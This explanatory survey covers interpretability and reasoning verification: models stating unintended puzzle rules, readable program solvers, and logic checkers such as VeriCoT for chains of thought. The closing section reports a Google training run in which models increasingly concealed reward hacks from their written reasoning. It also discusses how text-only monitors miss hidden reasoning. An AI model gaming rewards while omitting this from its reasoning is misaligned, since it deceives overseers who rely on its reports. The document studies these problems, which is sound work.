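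Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the AI company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. It challenges the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata argues that flaws in an early image network and weak tools misled researchers. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the general idea as a working hypothesis. Understanding what most neurons respond to would be a large step, though a full account would also have to explain how they work together.

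Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from seeking complete accounts of models' mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact. Complete accounts have proved difficult to obtain, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues described its shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

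Part of Lindsey's reasoning is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Investigators also need to know why a model has misbehaved. For that, they need to find the information that influenced a particular decision, but they may not need to understand every component.

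Anthropic's researchers are developing several tools for this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating activity into text, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

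## Puzzle solvers that reach right answers by unintended rules

The Python programs for attention heads were one model's attempt to describe another's behaviour. A language model can also state its own rule when it gives an answer. Grid puzzles are good for testing such rules because their designers have a particular rule in mind and know the correct answer.

ConceptARC, which Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, is a collection of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids beside transformed versions of them. The solver has to infer the rule behind the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The collection is a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of abstract reasoning that François Chollet introduced in 2019. ConceptARC covers 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids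 per puzzle, or 480 test grids in total.

Researchers usually score puzzle solvers only on whether their output grids are correct. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked three models to state their rules. They classed a rule as intended if it used the designer's concept, unintended if it fit all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples.

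### Sorting shapes by their colour codes

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 found this rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, used their colour codes to break ties, and removed the first two. It could break ties this way because the models received each grid as text, with a digit for each colour.

A made-up version with four shapes of equal size shows how both rules can fit the same example.

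| Position | Example grid | Test grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Blue (1) | Green (3) |
| Second | Yellow (4) | Blue (1) |
| Third | Cyan (8) | Grey (5) |
| Bottom | Red (2) | Magenta (6) |

In the example, both rules remove blue and red. In the test grid, the intended rule removes green and magenta, but the colour-code rule removes blue and green. The codes are arbitrary, so a rule that depends on their order fits the example by coincidence. Gemini's answer to the real puzzle was wrong.

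An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-lowest code. For a row with the codes 1, 2 and 3, this correctly gives 2. For 3, 1 and 2, it still gives 2, although the middle colour is 1. Claude's answer to the test grid was correct, so it counts as a success in an accuracy score.

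Unlike the driving model, which had a correct rule but confused pedestrians with red lights, this model reads the digits correctly but has a faulty rule.

### How often the models found the intended rule

When the grids were given as text, OpenAI's o3 gave the right answer 77.1% of the time, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People scored 73.0% in the original 2023 study. Beger and colleagues compared all three models' rules using runs in which the models could also write and run Python code. The last three columns of the table cover only right answers.

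| Solver | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 9% of people's. The figure for people leaves out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. The original study also didn't collect rules from people who answered wrongly, so nobody knows how often an unintended rule led them to a wrong answer.

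The published percentages imply that o3's answer was right 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%, and Claude's were 77% and 36%. Some puzzles may make both the intended rule and the right answer harder to find, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap is large in all three models.

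These comparisons depend on whether the stated rules describe what the models did. In the cases they examined with text, Beger and colleagues found by hand-checking that the answer matched the stated rule 92% to 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the rules describe the answers, but it doesn't prove that the models followed the rules to reach them. The rules also varied between attempts. When they ran each model three times on 48 test grids, all three rules fell into the same group for only about 55% of the grids. The comparisons therefore describe a model's general tendencies better than its method for any one puzzle.

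### Reading the puzzle from an image

People in the 2023 study saw coloured grids, not digits. When the models received images as well, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could use Python. Gemini and Claude stayed below 7% with or without Python.

On images, the models' rules were better than their scores suggest. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of test grids, and Gemini did so for 23.5% although it answered only 5.8% correctly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' understanding of the concepts in text and understated it in images.

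People might also notice numerical patterns if they had to solve the puzzles as digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but they argue that a high score on puzzles presented as digits doesn't establish that a model reasons with the concepts the benchmark is meant to test.

They also ran a small experiment with a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". The model's average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The substitution leaves the puzzles unchanged, so the model must have depended partly on the digits. It may have used their numerical order, as Gemini did, or just had more practice reading grids written in digits.

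### Ten test grids for each puzzle

Three test grids are too few to show whether a solver has a rule that works in general. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents software that generates new puzzles. Each puzzle is a program with a layout that sets out the scene, a selector that picks objects, and an action that changes them. The layout might place red squares around and inside a yellow rectangle, the selector might pick the squares inside, and the action might turn them green. If the selector instead picks objects above a reference object, the result is an "above and below" puzzle.

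Such a program can produce any number of grids with their correct answers. The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

Qwen3.5-27B had the highest average accuracy, 63.5%, of the eight open-weight language models tested. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid but 33% on counting puzzles. It solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93.2% of the puzzles and all ten in only 23.2%.

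If the model had either applied a perfect rule or failed completely on each puzzle, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If every grid had been an independent attempt with a 63.5% chance of success, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The real figure is between the two. The model may often have found a rule that works for only some grids, or it may have found the right rule and applied it carelessly. Mondorf and colleagues didn't collect the model's stated rules, so their results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

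Results from VARC, a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles, provide some evidence that the number of examples matters. With three examples per puzzle, VARC solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, this rose to 58.3%. Each extra example can rule out some of the wrong rules that fit the others.

To study how the models represent puzzles internally, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the list of numbers that a model produces after reading the three examples. They then calculated how often a puzzle's list was closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of one with a different label. Chance would give 50%. In one of Qwen3.5-27B's middle layers, the figure was 73.4% when the labels were actions, such as moving or recolouring, and 64.5% when they were the intended concepts. Puzzles that involve moving objects therefore tended to have similar representations,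 whether the objects were inside a container or above a line. Comparing only puzzles that looked alike lowered the figure for actions by just 1.8 points.

The model thus seems to have formed an abstraction that covers many different puzzles, though not the one ConceptARC uses to group them. The two sets of labels overlap, since half of the 16 concepts are operations, such as copying or counting. The finding is also only a correlation. To learn whether the model uses these representations to solve puzzles, researchers would have to alter the representations and see whether its answers change.

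### What current systems score

The models in both studies date from 2025 or have openly available weights, and the best systems now score much higher on the main ARC benchmarks. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on the private test, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. Four teams scored above 85%.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a solver into small interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). It scored 99.9% with a different set-up, called a provider adapter (EconoTimes, a news site, October 2026). Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, also with an adapter.

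The low accuracies in the earlier studies are therefore out of date. But the newer scores measure only whether answers are correct, not how often current systems use unintended rules.

### Rules that a computer can run

Some of the new systems write their rules as code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In that system, several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step then inspects and revises the proposed answers.

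Code makes it much easier to compare rival rules. The two rules for removing shapes could be written as follows, with each function returning the shapes to keep:

```
def intended(shapes):
    ordered = sorted(shapes, key=lambda s: s.row)
    return ordered[1:-1]

def unintended(shapes):
    ordered = sorted(shapes, key=lambda s: (s.size, s.colour))
    return ordered[2:]
```

A reader can see that the second function treats colour as a quantity. A computer can also run both functions on thousands of random grids and find one where their outputs differ. If a rule is written in words, someone has to decide exactly what it means before a computer can test it this way.

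When several programs fit the examples, a solver usually prefers the simplest, but these two are about equally simple. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes FairlySymbolic, a solver with no neural network that the team entered in the ARC-AGI-2 competition. As an additional check, FairlySymbolic looks for colours that appear in only one example and temporarily deletes any part of the program that selects objects by those colours. If the program then stops fitting the examples, the solver penalises it, because it may have memorised a single case. This check would not catch the colour-code rule, which doesn't mention any particular colour.

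Making the whole solver readable lowers performance. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a solver they built without neural networks. Its reasoning is fully readable, but it scored only 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles. Frieder's system is a compromise in which an unreadable neural network proposes readable programs. The system's last step can change the answers, though, so a reader would still have to check that the final grid came from the program.

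### Asking the user which program is right

If two candidate programs disagree about an input, the user can say which output is correct. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SmartLabel, a tool that chooses which inputs to ask the user about. The programs use a neural network to read images, so SmartLabel has to allow for mistakes by the network as well as by the program.

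In one example, a SmartLabel user wants to count the transactions above $5 in a handwritten ledger. For a list of four digits, the user gives the answer as 2. The network reads the first digit as 3 and the last as 7 with high confidence, but the second could be 0 or 8 and the third could be 6 or 9. If the tool used only the reading of 8 for the second digit, the correct program would return 3 and be rejected. SmartLabel instead uses conformal prediction to keep a list of plausible readings, and rejects a program only if none of them produces the user's answer.

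The drawback is that more wrong programs survive. The table shows four candidates and the answers they would give.

| The program counts digits that are | If the second digit is 0 | If the second digit is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 or 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 4 | 2 | 1 |
| From 3 to 7 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

All four can produce 2, so the tool needs to ask the user a question. Either answer about the second digit would eliminate at least one program, but if the tool asks about the third and the user says 9, all four remain. SmartLabel picks the question whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most programs, so it asks about the second digit. The user says 0, which rules out the program that counts 7s and 8s. The tool then repeats the process. It can also ask for the correct output for a new list, such as one containing only 7 and 8, which would distinguish the program that counts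 digits above 5 from the one that counts digits below 4.

Barnaby and colleagues tested SmartLabel on 112 tasks in editing photographs, searching for images and doing arithmetic with digits. It started with about 1,500 candidate programs on average and needed 4.9 rounds of questions, compared with 94 when questions were chosen at random. It found the right program in 98% of runs, compared with 65% for the better of two earlier methods, which assumed the network's readings were correct.

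The users in these tests were simulated and always answered correctly. Real people make mistakes, and one wrong answer could eliminate the program they want. SmartLabel also stops when the remaining programs all behave the same way on the available inputs. If every baseball bat in a photograph collection is in someone's hands, for example, questions about those photographs cannot separate "holding a bat" from "appearing in a picture with a bat".

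### Editing a learned visual concept

A user who can read the program may be able to correct it directly. *Pix2Code* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns visual concepts as programs. It receives some images that show a concept and some that don't. A neural network lists the objects in each image with their position, size, shape, colour and material. The system then searches for a program that is true of the images that show the concept and false of the others. When parts of programs prove useful repeatedly, it adds them to a library for later searches.

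The programs can apply to scenes unlike those in the examples. One checks whether every object is a cube, however many there are. It was 100% accurate on scenes with ten objects, while a neural network's accuracy fell from 77% on the original scenes to 56%. For this test, both systems learned from exact object descriptions instead of images.

Pix2Code can still learn an unintended rule. One concept required three blue objects and at least one other object, but Pix2Code's program only checked for more than two blue objects. It classified every test image correctly because none of the negative examples contained three blue objects and nothing else. Anyone who compares the program with the intended concept can see that it doesn't check for the other object.

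Wüst and colleagues tried two kinds of correction. For the first, they used a task whose concept was "all objects are metal and there exists one cube", but every object in the example images was also cyan. Both Pix2Code and the neural network learned to rely on the colour and did poorly on test images with other colours. The researchers then deleted "colour" and "cyan" from Pix2Code's library, along with every function that used them, and its accuracy rose to 100%. Someone had to know that colour was irrelevant, as with removing the opponent from the Pong player's list of objects. The edited library could also no longer express concepts such as "three grey objects".

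The other correction was to add functions to Pix2Code's language that count the objects with each attribute. Its score on concepts that involve counting then rose from 56% to nearly 90%, where guessing would give 50%. The intended rule had been hard to find without those functions, so a better choice of examples might not have helped much.

Readable programs can still overfit, as Wüst and colleagues acknowledge. For one concept, one of three training runs produced a program that fitted the example images too closely and did worse on larger scenes. The programs also depend on the network that lists the objects. On ordinary photographs, Pix2Code was 89% accurate at recognising the presence of a dog but only 68% accurate at recognising the presence of three people.

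### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Several rules can fit the same examples, and the designer's is only one of them. It therefore seems unfair to call an unintended rule wrong when it fits all the examples, and Beger and colleagues don't. They add that people sometimes want AI to find unfamiliar patterns, for instance in the study of proteins.

This defence works as long as new inputs share the pattern that the rule relies on. In one puzzle, coloured shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. The rule is somewhat reasonable because a covered shape loses cells, and it would have worked on all the test grids. But it would fail if a plus sign made of five cells lay on a square of 25. The square would have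 20 visible cells and a density of 0.8, while the plus sign's density would be 5/9, or about 0.56, so the rule would put the plus sign at the bottom.

The success rates of 96% and 55% for o3 suggest that this matters in practice, even on test grids that the same designers made. It matters more if someone uses the stated rule to predict what a system will do elsewhere.

For colour codes, there is also a test that doesn't depend on what the designer intended. Let S(E, x) be a solver's answer to test grid x after seeing the examples E, and let π be any exchange of colours. If the solver treats colours as arbitrary labels, then

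S(π(E), π(x)) = π(S(E, x)).

Recolouring the whole puzzle should only recolour the answer. If blue and cyan are swapped in the made-up puzzle, the example removes cyan and red, but the colour-code rule would still remove blue and red. The rule no longer fits the example, so a solver that had relied on it would have to find another.

### Who decides what is intended

Whether a rule counts as unintended is sometimes a matter of judgement. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule turned magenta cells black if they touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classified this as unintended because it uses connections between cells instead of the idea of one shape containing another. Yet a programmer might well define "outside" as being connected to the edge, and FairlySymbolic finds enclosed areas by a similar method, so the rule may differ from a person's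 mainly in how it is expressed.

Four members of the team independently classified 192 rules to check how consistent the classification was. Pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, which is reasonably good. Random disagreement is unlikely to explain why three times as many of o3's right answers as people's lacked an intended rule. If the classifiers shared a tendency to favour rules about objects over rules about cells, that could explain some of the difference, since people's rules mentioned objects more often. However, at least one person in the 2023 study had stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 test grids, so the intended rules were not just the designers' private preference.

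Running the rules would settle some of these disputes. A researcher could write Gemini's rule as code, run it on thousands of new grids generated by a program like those behind ConceptARC-100, and compare its answers with the intended ones. If the answers always matched, the two rules would differ only in wording, but a mismatch would show what Gemini's rule had missed. The result would still depend on the grids, because a generator that never produces a plus sign on top of a square would not reveal the fault in the density rule.

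## Checking a language model's written reasoning with logic

A computer can test a puzzle rule by running it on new grids, but it can't run the ordinary prose in which language models write most of their reasoning. Researchers call the steps a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. A solver can check these steps only after they are translated into formal logic. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate them. Its system, VeriCoT, checks every step, so it can find faults in the reasoning even when the final answer is right.

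### Does Charlie qualify for benefits?

Feng and colleagues explain VeriCoT with the question of whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. According to a document supplied with the question, children under 21 are eligible as long as they live with a parent. The model answers in four steps, and VeriCoT looks for support for each one.

| Step | Translation | Support |
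|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, LivesWith(Charlie, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Charlie) | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | For every x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then Qualifies(x) | The document |
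| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(Charlie) | The earlier steps |

A solver called Z3 checks a step by searching for a counterexample, a case in which all the established statements are true and the new one is false. Z3 finds one for the claim that Charlie is at most 18, because no established statement connects a person's age to their birth year. A language model therefore proposes the missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Charlie's age is then at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, so no counterexample remains.

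The rule in the third step differs from the document's, which sets the limit at 21. It still follows from the document's rule, since everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. The conclusion needs no further premises.

VeriCoT rejects any new premise that contradicts the established statements. If the statements included both "Charlie lives with Bob" and its opposite, no situation could make all of them true, so the solver would never find a counterexample and would accept any conclusion.

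### Ungrounded, contradictory and untranslatable steps

VeriCoT gives each step that fails one of three labels. A step is contradictory if the established statements imply its opposite. The conclusion that Charlie does not qualify, for example, would be contradictory. A step is ungrounded if VeriCoT cannot find premises that support it. The rule about children of 18 or younger would be ungrounded if the document contained no rule about age. These two labels correspond roughly to the older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

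A step is untranslatable if the solver's language cannot express it or if the translation keeps producing syntax errors. The translator first tries to use names it has already introduced, such as "birthYear". If these are not enough, it adds new ones, such as "age", and tries again. It stops after three rounds.

It is easy to confuse an ungrounded step with a contradictory one. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the model had claimed "Charlie is at most 15". But that claim is compatible with Charlie being at most 18, since both are true of a 14-year-old, so the step is only ungrounded. A contradiction would require another premise, that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

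Ungrounded steps were the most common failure in the tests. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models often rely on assumptions that sound plausible but have no support.

### How much a pass adds

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on puzzles made of short facts and rules, biomedical questions with research abstracts as sources, and tax law questions. They ran the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The table's figures for failed chains are calculated from the published figures.

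| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers when the chain passed | Right answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass is most informative for the rule puzzles, where about one answer in four was wrong overall but only about one in 17 was wrong when the chain passed. These puzzles suit the method because they state every relevant fact in short sentences that are easy to translate.

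For biomedical questions, accepting only answers with verified reasoning would discard three quarters of them and raise accuracy by less than three percentage points. In tax law, it would lower the share of wrong answers from 20% to 13%, which is more useful, but fewer than one chain of reasoning in six passes. In both fields, a failure is weak evidence of a wrong answer, since about four in five failed chains still ended in the right answer.

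Most passes depended on the search for missing premises. When Feng and colleagues turned it off, only 3.3% of chains passed on the rule puzzles, 2.9% on the biomedical questions and 0.6% on tax law. Adding premises is reasonable because people also leave out obvious facts, but it can also allow a chain with a gap in its argument to pass. A simpler checker that did not search for premises in this way passed only 4.8% of the tax-law chains, but 94.1% of the chains it passed had correct answers.

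These figures are based on answers, which only indirectly show whether VeriCoT judged the reasoning correctly. In a more direct test, people would examine the chains that passed and count the faulty ones.

### Correcting and retraining the model

A model can also use the labels to revise its reasoning. Feng and colleagues gave the model its failed chains with the translations and errors, and asked it to revise the chains. The pass rate rose to 60.1% on rule puzzles, 33.4% on biomedical questions and 25.2% on tax law. Accuracy changed little, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on the puzzles and rising by 0.6 points on the biomedical questions and 1.4 points on tax law. The model may therefore have mostly filled gaps or reworded steps. Such revisions can help a reader who wants a complete argument, but they are not evidence that the model reasoned its way to better answers.

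They also used VeriCoT to choose training data for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They trained one copy on randomly chosen chains written by Claude and another on chains that had passed the checks. They then gave the second copy preference training on pairs of chains for the same question, teaching it to favour the chain that passed.

| Training | Puzzles: right answers | Puzzles: chains passed | Biomedical: right answers | Biomedical: chains passed |
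|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 21.8% | 77.4% | 22.8% |
| Random chains | 47.3% | 24.6% | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| Chains that passed | 51.1% | 23.2% | 79.7% | 22.9% |
| Chains that passed, then preference training | 51.8% | 27.8% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

Verified chains improved accuracy over random chains by 3.8 points on the puzzles and 1.2 points on the biomedical questions, but they did not make the model's own chains more likely to pass verification. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger proportion of right answers among verified chains. VeriCoT therefore seems to have helped mainly by filtering out wrong answers, which is useful when nobody has labelled the right ones. Preference training raised the pass rate by about four points on each task but barely affected accuracy.

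### Separating bad translations from bad reasoning

If the translator misreads a sound step, the solver may reject a claim that the model never made. Three systems address this problem differently. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids free translation by making the model state its claims in a fixed format. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step twice and compares the results. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a translation if the solver cannot parse it.

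| System | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| SymStep | Whether a claim is compatible with earlier ones | As the model makes each claim |
| SymDiag | Whether each step is consistent and follows | After the model has finished |
| LogicTrack | Whether each step follows and has acceptable premises | As the model writes each step |

SymStep is designed mainly for logic puzzles in which, for example, three people each have a different pet and a different-coloured house. The model makes one claim at a time, such as "DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat". Simple software keeps a list of the remaining options for each person. When it accepts that Alice has the cat, it removes the cat from everyone else's list and fills in any answer that has only one option left. It rejects a claim that would leave someone with no options.

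The fixed format leaves almost nothing to mistranslate, but the check is weaker than VeriCoT's. The software starts with every option open and compares the model's claims only with one another. If the model's first claim is that Alice has a dog, the software accepts it even if a clue rules this out. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that an invented claim can pass this way.

With Claude Haiku, SymStep solved 12 of 14 puzzles that the researchers wrote. It solved all 14 when the software also gave hints about which undecided item had the fewest options left. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning solved none. On 35 puzzles from a public benchmark, the version with hints scored 97% and ordinary reasoning again scored zero. Most of the improvement seems to come from the hints. In an experiment that tested each feature separately, the model scored 100% with hints alone and 72% with checking alone.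 With hints about what to work on next, it rarely made a claim that the software rejected.

The comparison with ordinary reasoning also needs some caution. Haiku solved two of the 14 puzzles without writing any steps, so its score of zero with step-by-step reasoning is surprising. Usmanova and colleagues note that their baseline figures for a larger model, Claude Sonnet, need re-evaluation because the software that reads the answers had a fault. A similar fault could have affected the Haiku scores.

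### Translating each step twice

SymDiag is the only one of these systems designed to distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors. It turns a finished chain of reasoning into two programs in Prolog, a language for logical rules. It translates one closely from the original text and the other from a stricter restatement of each step, meant to expose hidden assumptions.

Suppose a chain contains the sentence "Charlie is a minor or a student and lives with Bob". One program might require Charlie to live with Bob in either case, and the other only if he is a student. If Charlie is a minor who lives alone, the sentence is false in the first program and true in the second. SymDiag treats a large disagreement like this as a translation error. It also tries small rewrites, such as renaming variables, and attributes the apparent fault to the translation if it then disappears. After these tests,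 it checks whether each step follows and can supply a counterexample for a step that does not.

Agreement between the programs is weaker evidence that both are right, because the same language model, GPTOSS-120B, writes them and may misread a sentence the same way twice. Methods that look for disagreement between networks have a similar problem when the networks learn the same reasoning shortcut.

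Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 chains that people had checked by hand, 30 from each of eight datasets covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They call a chain "faithful" if its answer is right and its steps contain no detectable fault, which is closer to validity than to matching the model's computation. SymDiag had an F1 score of 70.7 at telling faithful chains from unfaithful ones, the best of the methods compared, but it still made many mistakes. The score fell when the researchers removed the comparison of translations, and fell further when they removed the step-by-step checks.

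Cui and colleagues report that three rounds of feedback cut Prolog syntax errors in the translations from 20.1% to almost zero. But a program can run without errors and still misstate the original sentence. The feedback did little to reduce failures in the logic itself, which made up about 21% of cases at the start and most of the remaining 18.6% at the end.

The diagnoses also suggest that different models make different mistakes. Small models often got arithmetic wrong or left out premises. The larger GPTOSS-20B made fewer of these errors but more often invented rules or confused one kind of thing with another.

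### Checking while the model writes

An error in an early step can spoil everything after it, so LogicTrack checks each step before the model writes the next. The model must list the premises it is using, any background knowledge, and its new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into logic and also judges whether the premises are acceptable. The step then receives a score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × validity.

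Fidelity is 1 if the premises pass the judge's checks and are consistent with one another, and 0 otherwise. Validity is 1 if the solver proves that the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it, and between 0 and 1 if the solver can do neither. The weight λ sets how much each counts toward the score. If the score is below 0.8, the model has to rewrite the step, with a short explanation of what went wrong.

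The model gets two attempts at rewriting. If both fail, LogicTrack keeps the version with the highest score and moves on, so a finished chain may contain steps that never passed. LogicTrack retries a translation only if the solver cannot read it. If the translation is readable but wrong, LogicTrack attributes the error to the model's reasoning.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on eight benchmarks with seven models. When GPT-4o-mini did the reasoning, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, and the share of questions it answered correctly with a fully verified chain of reasoning rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. But on LogiQA, a set of logic questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.5%, even though the share of unverified steps dropped from 46.3% to 16.1%.

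On the tax-law questions, Hu and colleagues also measured what each part of the score contributed to accuracy.

| Model | Gain with the judge alone | Gain with the solver alone | Gain with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 points | 12.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 points | 9.6 points | 10.7 points |

Checking the premises with a language model improved the answers about as much as checking the logic with a solver. The solver increased the share of verified steps far more, which is unsurprising because it also determines which steps count as verified.

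Hu and colleagues then trained models on about 6,000 examples, many of which contained a faulty step followed by its correction. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 68.1% without any checking while it answered, but the share of its steps that failed the checks stayed at just over 40%. The training improved the model's answers, but there is much less evidence that the model learned to check its own logic.

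### Wrong translations and doubtful premises

Feng and colleagues say that a pass from the solver proves that the translated reasoning follows from the listed premises, but does not guarantee that the translation or the premises are right. A bad translation can hide a fault in the model's reasoning. If a model writes "everyone who qualifies lives with a parent" and the translator turns it into "everyone who lives with a parent qualifies", the solver checks a different rule from the one the model stated.

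People can look for such mistakes because the translation is readable, but they have to read the formula itself, not just the comments. In the Charlie example, the translator correctly writes in the formula that his age is at most 18, but the comment above it gives his age as "<18". This wrongly rules out 18, since someone born in 2005 could be 17 or 18 in 2023.

The premises are a separate weakness. Suppose the question stated only that Charlie lives with Bob. A language model might add the premise that Bob is Charlie's parent. The solver would accept it because it contradicts nothing, and every later step would then pass. VeriCoT can ask another language model to judge whether each premise is supported by the source or is acceptable common sense. In the tests, this judge accepted 87% to 96% of the premises taken from sources and 84% to 93% of those based on common sense. The judge can be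 wrong, so these rates may differ from the share of premises that are actually acceptable. If an argument needed three premises and each independently had an 84% chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable 59% of the time.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, suggest asking a language model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. If it can do both, its knowledge is inconsistent, and if it can do neither, it doesn't know whether the statement is true. In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. The method raised a combined accuracy score by about six points on two sets of factual questions, but partly by declining to judge doubtful cases.

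Allen and colleagues also use a logic in which a contradiction does not make everything provable. In a test on drug safety, their system flagged 92 contradictions, including an inference that opioids are not addictive, and could still reason about other drugs. A similar check would make VeriCoT's judge more cautious, though it would not catch a false claim that the model consistently labels true.

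### When the written reasoning leaves something out

A chain of reasoning may have true premises and be translated perfectly into logic, yet still differ from the computation that produced the answer. A model might recognise a familiar question, produce an answer and then write a valid argument for it. The solver would pass the argument because it checks only the text.

Researchers can test the connection between the written reasoning and the answer by changing the text, much as they change a network's internal values in an interchange intervention. For example, they can edit the first step so that Charlie was born in 2000 and let the model continue. He would be at least 22 in 2023, so the conclusion should change. If the model still answers that he qualifies, the date in its reasoning probably did not determine its answer, although the model might also have detected that the edit conflicts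 with the question.

Training can weaken the connection between what models write and what they do. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, and looked for reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

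If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

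A logic checker could not have found the missing admissions, because a chain that leaves out a hack can be just as valid as one that mentions it, or even easier to verify. Preference training on VeriCoT's verdicts also rewards a model for writing chains that pass. Feng and colleagues report that this training produced more passing chains, but pass rates and accuracy do not measure whether those chains had more influence on the answers.

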